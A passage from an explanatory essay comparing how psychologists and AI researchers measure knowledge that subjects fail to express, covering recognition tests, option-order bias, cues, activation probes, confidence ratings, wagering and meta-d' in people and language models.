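| Doing that and also defining the word correctly (four models only) | 3.9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

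The last row leaves out words that a model could pick out but not define. The harshest count treats those words and the ones with mixed results as unrecognised. The ratios then fall to 1.7 to 1 in English and 0.65 to 1 in Chinese, so the models recognised fewer Chinese words than they missed. The figure of 11.2 to 1 therefore depends as much on the options as on the models.

### Removing option-order bias

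Language models often prefer an option because of its position or its letter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this by putting the correct answer in position A for every question in a test, then in position B, and so on. An unbiased model would score the same each time. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options reduced performance by 13% to 75%.

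If the correct answer were always A, a model that always chose A would score 100% even with no relevant knowledge. Xia and colleagues' design prevents this, because such a model would be right in only one of the four option orders and so fail the recognition test. Option-order bias therefore can't have produced their high recognition rates, though it may have hidden some weak knowledge.

Shuffling the options at random stops a biased model from scoring above chance on average, but the bias can still override weak knowledge on any one question. A better remedy is to ask each question in several orders and average the results. Suppose the model's log probability for option $o$ in order $r$ is

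$$\log P_r(o) = s_o + b_{p} - c_r,$$

where $s_o$ is how well the option fits the question, $b_p$ is the model's preference for the position $p$ that the option occupies, and $c_r$ is the same for every option in that order. If each option appears once in each position, every option's average contains the same mixture of position preferences. The averages then differ only in $s_o$.

If a model's knowledge favours the right answer to a two-option question by 0.4 in log-odds, a preference for position A worth 1.0 can still make it answer wrongly. When the right answer is at A, its log-odds are 1.4 and the model gives it a probability of 80%. When it is at B, its log-odds are −0.6 and its probability is 35%, so the model picks the wrong answer. Averaging the log-odds across the two orders gives 0.4, or a probability of 60%, which favours the right answer.

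Rotating four options so that each appears once in every position takes four orders, whereas trying every possible order takes 24. Rotation is enough if the bias depends only on position, but it doesn't fully vary which options appear next to each other. According to *Hearing the Order* (2025), averaging over either set of orders consistently reduces the bias. *GYROval* reports that telling a model the order is random, or asking it to reason step by step, doesn't eliminate the bias.

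A model's small overall bias toward certain answer letters can hide a large bias on some questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that, when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness in a model's choice of letters equals the share of questions on which reordering the options changes its choice, multiplied by the unevenness on those questions. If reordering changes the choice on 10% of questions, a 40-point spread between letters on those questions becomes a 4-point spread overall. The model probably has only weak knowledge on the affected questions, and questions of that kind are often the ones an auditor cares about.

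### A first letter as a cue

Because a model can pass a recognition test by elimination, Xia and colleagues relied mainly on a test without options. After a model had failed on a word 21 times, they told it the first letter of the English word or the first character of the Chinese one, and asked again. For comparison, they also asked again without a cue. They needed this comparison because they had selected words that the model had failed to produce, and some of those failures were just bad luck. These are the shares of words that the models then produced:

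| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Another try without a cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue added 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, and it helped every model in both languages. When told that the word began with "u", the largest Qwen model produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. The models did worse with a wrong letter than with no cue, so the extra prompt did not help by itself.

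The first letter might have helped only by showing the models which of several good answers the researchers wanted. To check this, three annotators judged whether each of the 640 English definitions fit only one word, and by majority vote 330 did. The cue added 50.5 points for these words, almost the same as for the full set, so ambiguity doesn't explain the effect.

After the correct cue, the models also produced many words that they had failed to recognise. In English, they produced 49% of these words, compared with 63% of the words they had recognised. An auditor therefore can't treat failure on a four-option test as proof that a model lacks the knowledge.

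### Remembering a word or searching for it

Xia and colleagues can't tell whether the cue helps a model retrieve a word it already associates with the definition or helps it search the words it knows for one that fits. To try to narrow this down, they gave four models the first letters of other words. When the cue came from an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. The models were therefore not assembling new strings to fit the cue. But they had been told to give a real word, so a search through real words would produce the same result.

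When the cue came from a decoy, the models sometimes produced the decoy. Under the same scoring, they produced the right word after its own cue more often than the decoy after the decoy's cue, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.9 in English and 1.6 to 2.0 in Chinese. A search could also explain this difference, because the decoys generally fitted the definitions less well.

The most informative comparison used only decoys that fitted as well as the right word. In English, the models produced the right word 62% of the time and the decoy 33%. A simple search for a word that fits wouldn't favour either, so this is some evidence of retrieval. But it comes from only 44 definitions, and the 95% interval for the difference is 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the difference was about one point. The right words may also have had other advantages, such as appearing more often in training alongside words from the definition.

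This matters less to an auditor than to a psychologist. In the earlier example, a developer tried to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry. A user who gets a compound's name from that model by supplying its first letter has the name either way. The auditor should therefore try cues that a user might plausibly have. The auditor also needs the controls, because a cue that contains most of the answer would elicit it even from a model that had never learned it.

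Reasoning can also help models produce missing words without a cue. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, production was 31 points higher in English and 6 points higher in Chinese than with the same number of ordinary retries. So in many of the English failures, the models could produce the word, but not immediately.

No people took the same tests, so the results can't show how closely the models' failures resemble the human tip-of-the-tongue state. Results for the two languages aren't directly comparable either, because the researchers drew the words from different dictionaries and measured their frequency in different ways.

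### Facts that larger models fail to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a much stronger cue on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they showed the model the passage leading up to the fact. They said the model had "encoded" the fact if it could usually complete the statement or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. They said it "knew" the fact only if it could also answer four questions without the passage. Two asked about the fact directly, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

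GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on at least one of the two tasks with the passage, but counted as recalled only if the model succeeded on all four questions without it.

The reversed questions give clearer evidence. GPT-5 met the standard for 83% of the facts it had encoded when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. When the models were given answer options, none of them found reversed questions harder than direct ones. They could have eliminated wrong options, but that would explain this result only if elimination helped more with reversed questions than with direct ones. More likely, the models had the connection between band and venue but could not always use it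 in both directions.

Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but not recalled directly. It recovered no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, so it mostly helped the models recall facts they had already encoded. An auditor who tests a model only with reasoning switched off may greatly underestimate what users can get from it.

### Ranking answers with K

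Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on which answer a model happens to give. They collect many possible answers to a question and use the model to give each one a score. Their measure, $K$, is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(a) > S(w)\right].$$

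$A$ is the set of correct answers, $W$ is the set of wrong ones, $S$ is the score, and the bracket equals 1 when the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5.

The scores can come from the model's output or from its internal activations. This table shows three kinds of score the researchers obtained from Google's Gemma 2 9B for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

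| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

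Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so $K$ is 3/8. When the model judges each answer, "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo" beats two, so $K$ is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so $K$ is 1.

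The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, so a researcher who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected it. $K$ depends only on how the answers are ranked, so, like $d'$, it isn't affected by where this response criterion is set.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them. For every model and every kind of question, the probe gave a higher $K$ than any score from the model's output. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama was much better at judging answers than at writing them, so an auditor could have found most of its knowledge without a probe.

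For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer by hand, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% when they also required the model to have less than a 1% chance of writing the correct answer.

In these cases, adding the right answer by hand turns the exercise into a recognition test. The activations might favour an author's name because it suits the language or period of the title. To rule this out, the researchers could also have added plausible wrong answers that the model had never written, as Xia and colleagues did with their decoys.

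The researchers also used the probe to choose the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, which raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the samples, so the models' failure to write the correct answer was the main obstacle to using this knowledge.

### When the output already contains the answer

A probe may seem to uncover hidden knowledge when the model's output probabilities contain almost as much information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. The model said yes every time, but only half of the conclusions followed, so its accuracy was 50%.

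A probe could nevertheless tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Given one of each at random, it scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. This measure, called AUC, resembles $K$ but compares scores across questions. Without a probe, the difference between the model's own log probabilities for yes and no gave an AUC of 89%. The difference in favour of yes was slightly smaller when the conclusion was invalid, but the model never answered no.

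This is an extreme version of the response bias in blindsight. When the researchers moved the threshold by a single fixed amount, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The probe's advantage over the output probabilities also shrank as models grew, from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output. This is convincing for their logic task, but it doesn't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who had also ranked answers by the model's probability of judging them correct. Moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking, so it could not have closed the gap they found between the probe and the output. The results may differ because one study tested logic and the other obscure facts. An auditor should compare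 any probe with the best ranking available from the output, and describe knowledge as hidden only if the probe does better.

### Whether a probe finds the answer or learns it

Researchers train a probe on examples labelled right or wrong, so it may learn the answers from the labels instead of finding them in the network. A probe trained on statements about who wrote a thousand books could do well on those books even if the network stored no information about them. It could also learn to score longer answers higher if those tend to be right.

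The basic precaution is to test the probe on facts it wasn't trained on. Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training set. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody asked about in one set was an answer in the other. Villuri and colleagues went further and tested each probe on a form of argument absent from its training.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. Otherwise, most of the correct examples would have come from those questions and most of the wrong ones from questions it couldn't answer. The probe might then have learned to recognise familiar questions, which wouldn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

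Most researchers use a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself. They can also shuffle the labels before training, and if the probe still does well on new items, the test is flawed. Xia and colleagues used this control on probes that predicted whether a model would fail to name a word, and the score fell to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

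A probe can pass all these checks and still detect something uninteresting. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems, leaving only the conclusions, a probe still reached 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the full problems. Many of the invalid conclusions evidently looked implausible on their own. In another test, where models wrote the conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes.

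Another check is to train the probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. The other model's activations generally worked about as well. The probes could have been detecting how hard the questions were, because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

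When the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Xia and colleagues found that the average failure rate of the other five models predicted a model's naming failures better than a probe of its own activations did. A probe may still help an auditor predict errors, but its success is weak evidence that a model has private knowledge of its own limits.

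### Knowing that a problem has no solution

Finding real information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, published in July 2026, tested seven models on 313 solvable mathematical problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked necessary information or contained a contradiction. The models often made up answers to the unsolvable ones. The study used two linear probes, one to read whether a problem was solvable and the other to read whether the model would treat it as solvable.

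A linear probe measures activations along one direction in the network's internal space. The researchers compared the two probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine ranged from 0.26 for Llama 3.1 to 0.65 for one of the four Qwen models. The directions were therefore different but related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. Some of the difference could be error in the probes, because two imperfect estimates of the same direction would also differ.

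When the prompt said that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the second probe's reading changed on 27% to 55% of unsolvable problems, and only the first probe's on 8% to 13%. The researchers conclude that the prompt mainly changed the models' responses, not their knowledge. But their method makes this result likely. They trained the first probe on several prompts together, always using the true answer as the label. It therefore learned to give the same reading whatever the prompt said, whereas the second probe's label changed with the model's response.

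The researchers also tried to change the models' behaviour by pushing their activations along these directions. In a small Qwen model, pushing strongly at every step made it reject more than half of the solvable problems. Pushing only when the first probe's score passed a threshold avoided most of these errors, and the model still rejected more of the unsolvable problems. In the Llama 3.1 and Gemma models, the same interventions shifted the internal readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models called a problem unsolvable. Both probes had performed well above chance on these models, so an auditor with only their scores would not have known that the interventions would leave the models' answers unchanged.

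## Confidence ratings and wagers

By the late 1990s, psychologists who believed in implicit learning based their case mainly on people's confidence in their answers. Researchers now ask language models for confidence ratings too. In both cases, the conclusion depends on how readily the subject calls an answer a guess and on what the researcher accepts as a measure of confidence.

### The guessing and zero-correlation criteria

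In 1995, Zoltan Dienes and three other psychologists proposed two criteria for identifying knowledge that people are unaware of having. Under the guessing criterion, people have such knowledge if they beat chance on the answers they call guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, they have it if they beat chance overall but are no more accurate when confident than when unsure. *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) applied both criteria to letter strings.

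Suppose a volunteer sorts 100 strings, half of them legal, and says "guess" or "sure" after each one. Here are some invented results:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| "Sure" | 45 | 15 | 75% |

Someone who was really guessing would get 20 of the 40 "guesses" right on average, and 26 or more about 4% of the time, so the results narrowly meet the guessing criterion. The zero-correlation criterion is harder to apply, because a small experiment can't establish that confidence and accuracy are unrelated. The volunteer was ten points more accurate when sure, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 28 points, which is compatible with no relation and also with a strong one.

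A cautious volunteer could produce the same table without any unconscious knowledge. Suppose she has a hunch about every string and knows how good each hunch is. Her hunches have a 65% chance of being right on 40 strings and a 75% chance on the other 60. If she says "sure" only when the chance is at least 70%, she will on average get 26 of her 40 "guesses" right, and 45 of the other 60. She was aware of knowing something about every string, including the ones she called guesses. A strict response criterion can look like a lack of awareness, as it can when blindsight patients deny seeing a light.

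Experimenters try to prevent this by defining "guessing" for volunteers. Dienes and Seth told theirs that it meant having no knowledge at all, so that their answer was no better than a coin flip. This probably helps, but nobody can check whether a volunteer keeps to the definition on every trial.

Caution is less of a problem for the zero-correlation criterion, because a cautious volunteer would still be more accurate when she was more confident, and enough trials would reveal the correlation. But if all her hunches had the same 65% chance of being right, her confidence could not predict her accuracy, even if she knew that chance exactly.

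### Betting on an answer

In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed replacing confidence ratings with post-decision wagering, in which a person answers, then bets a small or large amount that the answer is right. They argued that people who want to win will bet high when they know they are right, so their bets show awareness more directly than what they say.

If a person stakes $w$ on an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right, the average gain is

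$$w\,p - w(1 - p) = w(2p - 1).$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, so anyone with the slightest confidence should make the larger bet. A low bet should therefore mean that the person thinks the answer is a pure guess.

The blindsight patient G.Y. was one of the first people to take the test. According to *Post-decision wagering*, he staked 1 or 2 on each visual judgment and did not consistently bet high when he was right about stimuli in his blind area. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) adds that he bet well when the stimuli were strong enough, even in his blind area. In the grammar version, people sorted strings better than chance but bet poorly. They bet well once the experimenters explained the rules, even though showing each string for less time kept their accuracy the same.

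Bets also suit subjects who can't describe their confidence. Psychologists have asked three-year-olds to divide ten tokens between possible answers, and have trained rhesus monkeys to stake tokens on what they saw or remembered. The monkeys staked more when they were right, but their answers were also well above chance when they staked the least. By the 1995 criteria, they were aware of only some of what they knew.

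The trouble with bets is that most people dislike losing more than they like winning. Suppose a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. A bet is then worth

$$w\,p - 2w(1 - p) = w(3p - 2),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two-thirds. The volunteer with the 65% and 75% hunches would now bet low on the 40 strings and high on the 60. Her bets would reproduce the table above, although she knew her odds exactly.

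Dienes and Seth tested whether this happens. Seventy students memorised 15 strings and then sorted 60 new ones. Forty of them bet one or two sweets on each answer, while the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups sorted about equally well (65% and 67% correct), but the bettors bet only one sweet 63% of the time, while the others said they were guessing 46% of the time. Across both groups, students were right 73% of the time when confident and 60% when not. The students were therefore aware of some of their knowledge, but they also beat chance when they guessed.

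The researchers also measured the students' dislike of risk by asking how much they would pay for a lottery ticket. Among the students who bet, those who disliked risk more seemed less aware of what they knew (a correlation of 0.52 between the ticket price and how well their bets tracked their accuracy). Among those who rated their confidence in words, the researchers found no significant relation. Bets were also no better than words at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* likewise disputes the claim that bets measure awareness directly.

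Dienes and Seth's remedy was "no-loss gambling". People choose whether to bet on their own answer or on a random process, and they lose nothing if the bet fails. Someone who knows that an answer has a 65% chance of being right should prefer it to a coin toss, however much they dislike losing. When people were just as ready to bet on the random process as on their own answers, those answers were still right more often than chance would predict. This is better evidence than an ordinary guess or a low bet, because neither dislike of losses nor a strict use of the word "guess" explains it. Someone with a very slight hunch might still not care which bet they took, because the odds would barely differ.

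### Meta-d' and differences in accuracy

Confidence ratings are informative if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But people who are better at a task also have better evidence to base their confidence on, so comparing two people's ratings can be misleading.

Imagine two ideal observers who have to tell two patterns apart. Each chooses the pattern that the evidence favours, and says "sure" if the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the neutral point. They differ only in their sensitivity, $d'$:

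| | $d'$ = 1 | $d'$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 69% | 84% |
| "Sure" when right | 45% | 59% |
| "Sure" when wrong | 22% | 14% |

Both observers use all their evidence in the same way. The observer with a $d'$ of 2 seems to have far more insight into their own mistakes only because they have more evidence.

Meta-$d'$ is a measure that psychologists developed to deal with this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person actually gave. Suppose someone with a $d'$ of 2 says "sure" on 45% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of only 1 would give those ratings, so this person's meta-$d'$ is 1. The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is then

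$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1}{2} = 0.5.$$

Both ideal observers have a ratio of 1. A ratio of 0 means confidence has no relation to accuracy, as the zero-correlation criterion requires. The ratio can exceed 1 if a person gets more evidence between answering and rating. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, note that recent work has found the ratio isn't completely independent of accuracy, but still recommend it for two-choice tasks.

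### Networks that bet on their own answers

Pasquali and colleagues built neural network systems that could place bets, to find out what a system needs to judge its own answers. Each system had two connected networks. The first learned to reproduce its input pattern, and its strongest output served as its answer. The second compared the first network's input with its output and bet high or low. The researchers trained it to bet high when the answer was right and low when the answer was wrong.

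To simulate blindsight, Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 of these network pairs to recognise where a stimulus was, then tested them on the same patterns with and without added noise. The networks were right 80% of the time on clear patterns and 78.5% on noisy ones. Their bets matched their accuracy on 66% of clear trials but only 48.5% of noisy ones. The researchers concluded that the networks bet at chance level on noisy patterns, much as G.Y. had done.

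The full breakdown, which follows from their figures, suggests a different conclusion:

| Share of all trials | Clear patterns | Noisy patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Right, bet high | 50.5% | 29% |
| Right, bet low | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| Wrong, bet high | 4.5% | 2% |
| Wrong, bet low | 15.5% | 19.5% |

On noisy patterns, the networks bet high on 37% of their right answers and 9% of their wrong ones, so their bets carried information. On clear patterns, the figures were 63% and 23%. If we treat a high bet on a right answer as a hit and a high bet on a wrong one as a false alarm, the $d'$ of the bets is about 1.0 with noise and 1.1 without. Noise made the networks bet high less often, but barely affected how well their bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The share of matching bets doesn't show this, because a network that bet high every time would have scored 78.5% on the noisy patterns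 without any ability to judge individual answers.

This simulation therefore fits Phillips's view, which attributes much of blindsight to a strict criterion, better than it fits a loss of self-knowledge. It is weak evidence about which view is true of G.Y., because the researchers chose how to produce the simulated impairment.

For the grammar simulation, Pasquali and colleagues trained the betting network on random patterns and then fixed its connections. They trained the other network on strings for either a short or a long period. After short training, the pairs sorted 71.8% of strings correctly, and their bets matched their accuracy on 56% of trials. After long training, they sorted 98% correctly. People's accuracy had stayed the same before and after they learned the rules, but the networks' accuracy rose, so their improvement in betting is harder to interpret. Much of it could come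 from better evidence, the problem that the meta-$d'$ ratio addresses.

In both simulations, the betting network bet poorly even though it had finished learning to read the other network before the test. The cause was noisy input in one simulation and the other network's brief training in the second. An auditor who finds that a system's confidence is uninformative therefore can't conclude that the system lacks a working mechanism for judging its answers.

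In 2025 Vargas and colleagues, including Pasquali and Cleeremans, published a follow-up in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They asked whether a betting network improves performance. On the grammar task, adding one raised accuracy from 54% to 57%, while letting activity build up gradually in the main network raised it to 61%. On the blindsight task, the betting network alone made no significant difference. They didn't report how well the bets tracked accuracy, so their results don't show whether the newer networks reproduce the human pattern.

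### Stated confidence in language models

Servajean and Servajean used meta-$d'$ to test three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Newer models have replaced all three, so the method is more useful now than the exact scores. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each task used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences.

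The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. The models' stated confidence therefore reflected much of the evidence behind their answers, but never all of it. Three of the nine results show why the ratio matters. AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, with 0.5 expected from uninformative ratings:

| Model and task | $d'$ | AUC of ratings | Meta-$d'$/$d'$ |
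|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Judged by AUC, DeepSeek's confidence ratings were good on one task and almost useless on another. But the missing word was much harder to detect, and the ratio, which measures how much of the available evidence reaches the ratings, was about the same on both tasks. Mistral's result had a lower AUC than DeepSeek's best but a higher ratio. An auditor should still use the AUC to decide whether users can rely on a model's ratings.

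The researchers also tested whether the models became more careful when a mistake would have serious consequences. If the prompt described one of the two answers as high-risk, GPT-5 gave that answer less readily on every task. The other two models usually shifted in the same direction, but less. Bets would therefore be as hard to interpret for models as they are for people, since a low bet might reflect how the prompt describes losses. GPT-5's $d'$ also changed in some cases, by as much as 41%, so describing the risk sometimes affected how well it did the task as well as how cautious it was.

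### Open questions and the choice of scale

Meta-$d'$ requires a choice between two alternatives, which most questions to language models don't involve. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) argues that meta-$d'$ has no clear meaning for open-ended questions. Some researchers treat right answers as signal and wrong answers as noise, and use the confidence ratings to calculate both $d'$ and meta-$d'$. Both numbers then come from the same table, so their ratio will be close to 1 however well the model can judge its own answers. Cacioli used this method in an earlier version of the study but abandoned it.

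The replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we know the confidence:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct}; \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence rating, and the numerator is how much the rating reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it always reveals whether the answer is right. For the volunteer who sorted 100 strings, it is about 0.01, because knowing whether the volunteer said "guess" or "sure" barely changes the odds that an answer is right.

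Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions, at seven levels of randomness in their word choice. The study measured confidence by the average log probability of the words in the answer rather than by asking the models. On one set of questions, this confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct. The most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the least informative confidence. Answering only the half of the questions on which it was most confident raised its accuracy from 63% to 80%. The same policy raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 from 48% to 74%.

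Mistakes in marking can distort these results. Cacioli's original scoring program missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly because the right name was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral's confidence dropped from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The correction also removed most of the evidence for an earlier finding that less accurate models have more informative confidence. An auditor who measures confidence therefore needs to check the marking first, because marking a right answer wrong makes justified confidence look like overconfidence.

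The rating scale also matters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those were right.

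Dai and Wang then varied the scale. All the models had a higher ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ with a 0–20 scale than with a 0–100 scale, though the gain was often small.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

However, Dai and Wang calculated $d'$ from the confidence ratings, which Cacioli rejects, so their ratios aren't comparable with Servajean and Servajean's. Part of the drop on the 60–100 scale may also come from how they defined high confidence. They converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and counted ratings above 0.9 or 0.95 as high. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the ordinary scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so with the 0.9 threshold, a model that kept giving 95 to its surest answers would have stopped counting as highly confident. The clustering on a few numbers doesn't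 depend on how $d'$ was calculated or where the threshold was set, and it means small differences between a model's ratings may reflect a preference for round numbers.

### Confidence in words that models can't name

The models in Servajean and Servajean's study could say something useful about their confidence. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, where six models tried to name words from their definitions, stated confidence was close to worthless. Before each attempt, a model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. The researchers compared several ways of predicting whether it would fail to name the word:

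| Signal | AUC for failing to name the word |
|---|---|
| Stated rating, with instructions to use the full scale | 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked whether it could pick out the word | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Disagreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Probability that its own answer was correct | 0.72 to 0.84 |

The gap between the first and last rows makes stated confidence look weaker than it is. The model gave its rating before trying to answer, and the rating concerned its ability to recognise a word, whereas the probability in the last row concerned an answer it had already given. By the information criterion, these are different tests. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because both signals concern the same question and are available before the model answers. There, the probability of "Yes"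 was slightly more informative.

Xia and colleagues also let the models reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. These replies had no detectable relation to whether a model could recognise the word it had failed to name. How often they occurred depended mostly on which model was answering. On the same English words, 14 models each gave between 4 and 1,468 such replies, while the number of words each model recognised but couldn't name varied less, from 132 to 521.

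The larger Llama model claimed partial knowledge more often when the researchers asked straight after rejecting its wrong answer, but the claims were no more informative. In new conversations, it gave this reply for 10 of 1,503 words. When asked straight after a rejection, it gave the reply for 78% of the words it could recognise but not name, and about as often for words it couldn't recognise.

Even the better signals mainly showed whether an answer was wrong. None reliably distinguished words a model could recognise from words it couldn't. An auditor could use them to flag likely mistakes, but not to find out whether a model has knowledge it failed to produce.

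### A model that never learned to say it didn't know

Developers usually train language models to answer questions helpfully and to admit ignorance, so it is hard to tell where their expressions of doubt come from. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* by training a small model (318 million parameters) only to predict text in Classical Chinese. They then compared its perplexity on descriptions of real and invented historical events. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to a text.

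The finished model's average perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, based on 92 descriptions of each kind. It was 4.24 times as high when a real person did something fictional, such as a famous poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying. The model had therefore learned something about which events went with which people, as well as what historical writing looks like.

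The researchers used a smaller set of descriptions to track the model through training. The ratio for invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in about 2% to 8% of its responses to unfamiliar questions, with no upward trend. The rise in the ratio is weak evidence because it comes from three descriptions of each kind in a single training run. The finding that the model rarely expressed doubt is better supported, because the researchers found the same in seven other models trained on English or Japanese.

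The Classical Chinese model produced phrases of doubt more often on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Ministers in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, so the phrase is a sign of politeness. An auditor who counted such phrases would wrongly conclude that the model had more knowledge of the unfamiliar topics than the familiar ones.

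Still, this isn't quite a failed report test. The researchers measured perplexity on descriptions they had written, but looked for doubts that the model volunteered in its own text. They also hadn't trained the model to answer questions about its own knowledge. Their results show that predicting text doesn't by itself lead a model to express doubt when it should, but leave open whether the model could ever report what it knows.

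### Whether a probability is a report

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether its last answer was correct. The model could write "Yes", give a rating of 95, or assign a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.4 to "No". Each of these could count as a report because it responds to a question about what the model knows. The average log probability that Cacioli used could not count as a report, because it comes from the answer itself. It resembles the time a person takes to reply, which may indicate doubt even if the person doesn't report any.

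The auditor's choice of confidence measure can decide whether there is a dissociation. If the auditor accepts only stated ratings, Xia and colleagues' models had information about their likely failures that they could not report, but they could report some of it if the auditor accepts the probability of "Yes". Similarly, a finer rating scale might have shown that the volunteer's "guesses" in the table of invented results at the start of this section were hunches.

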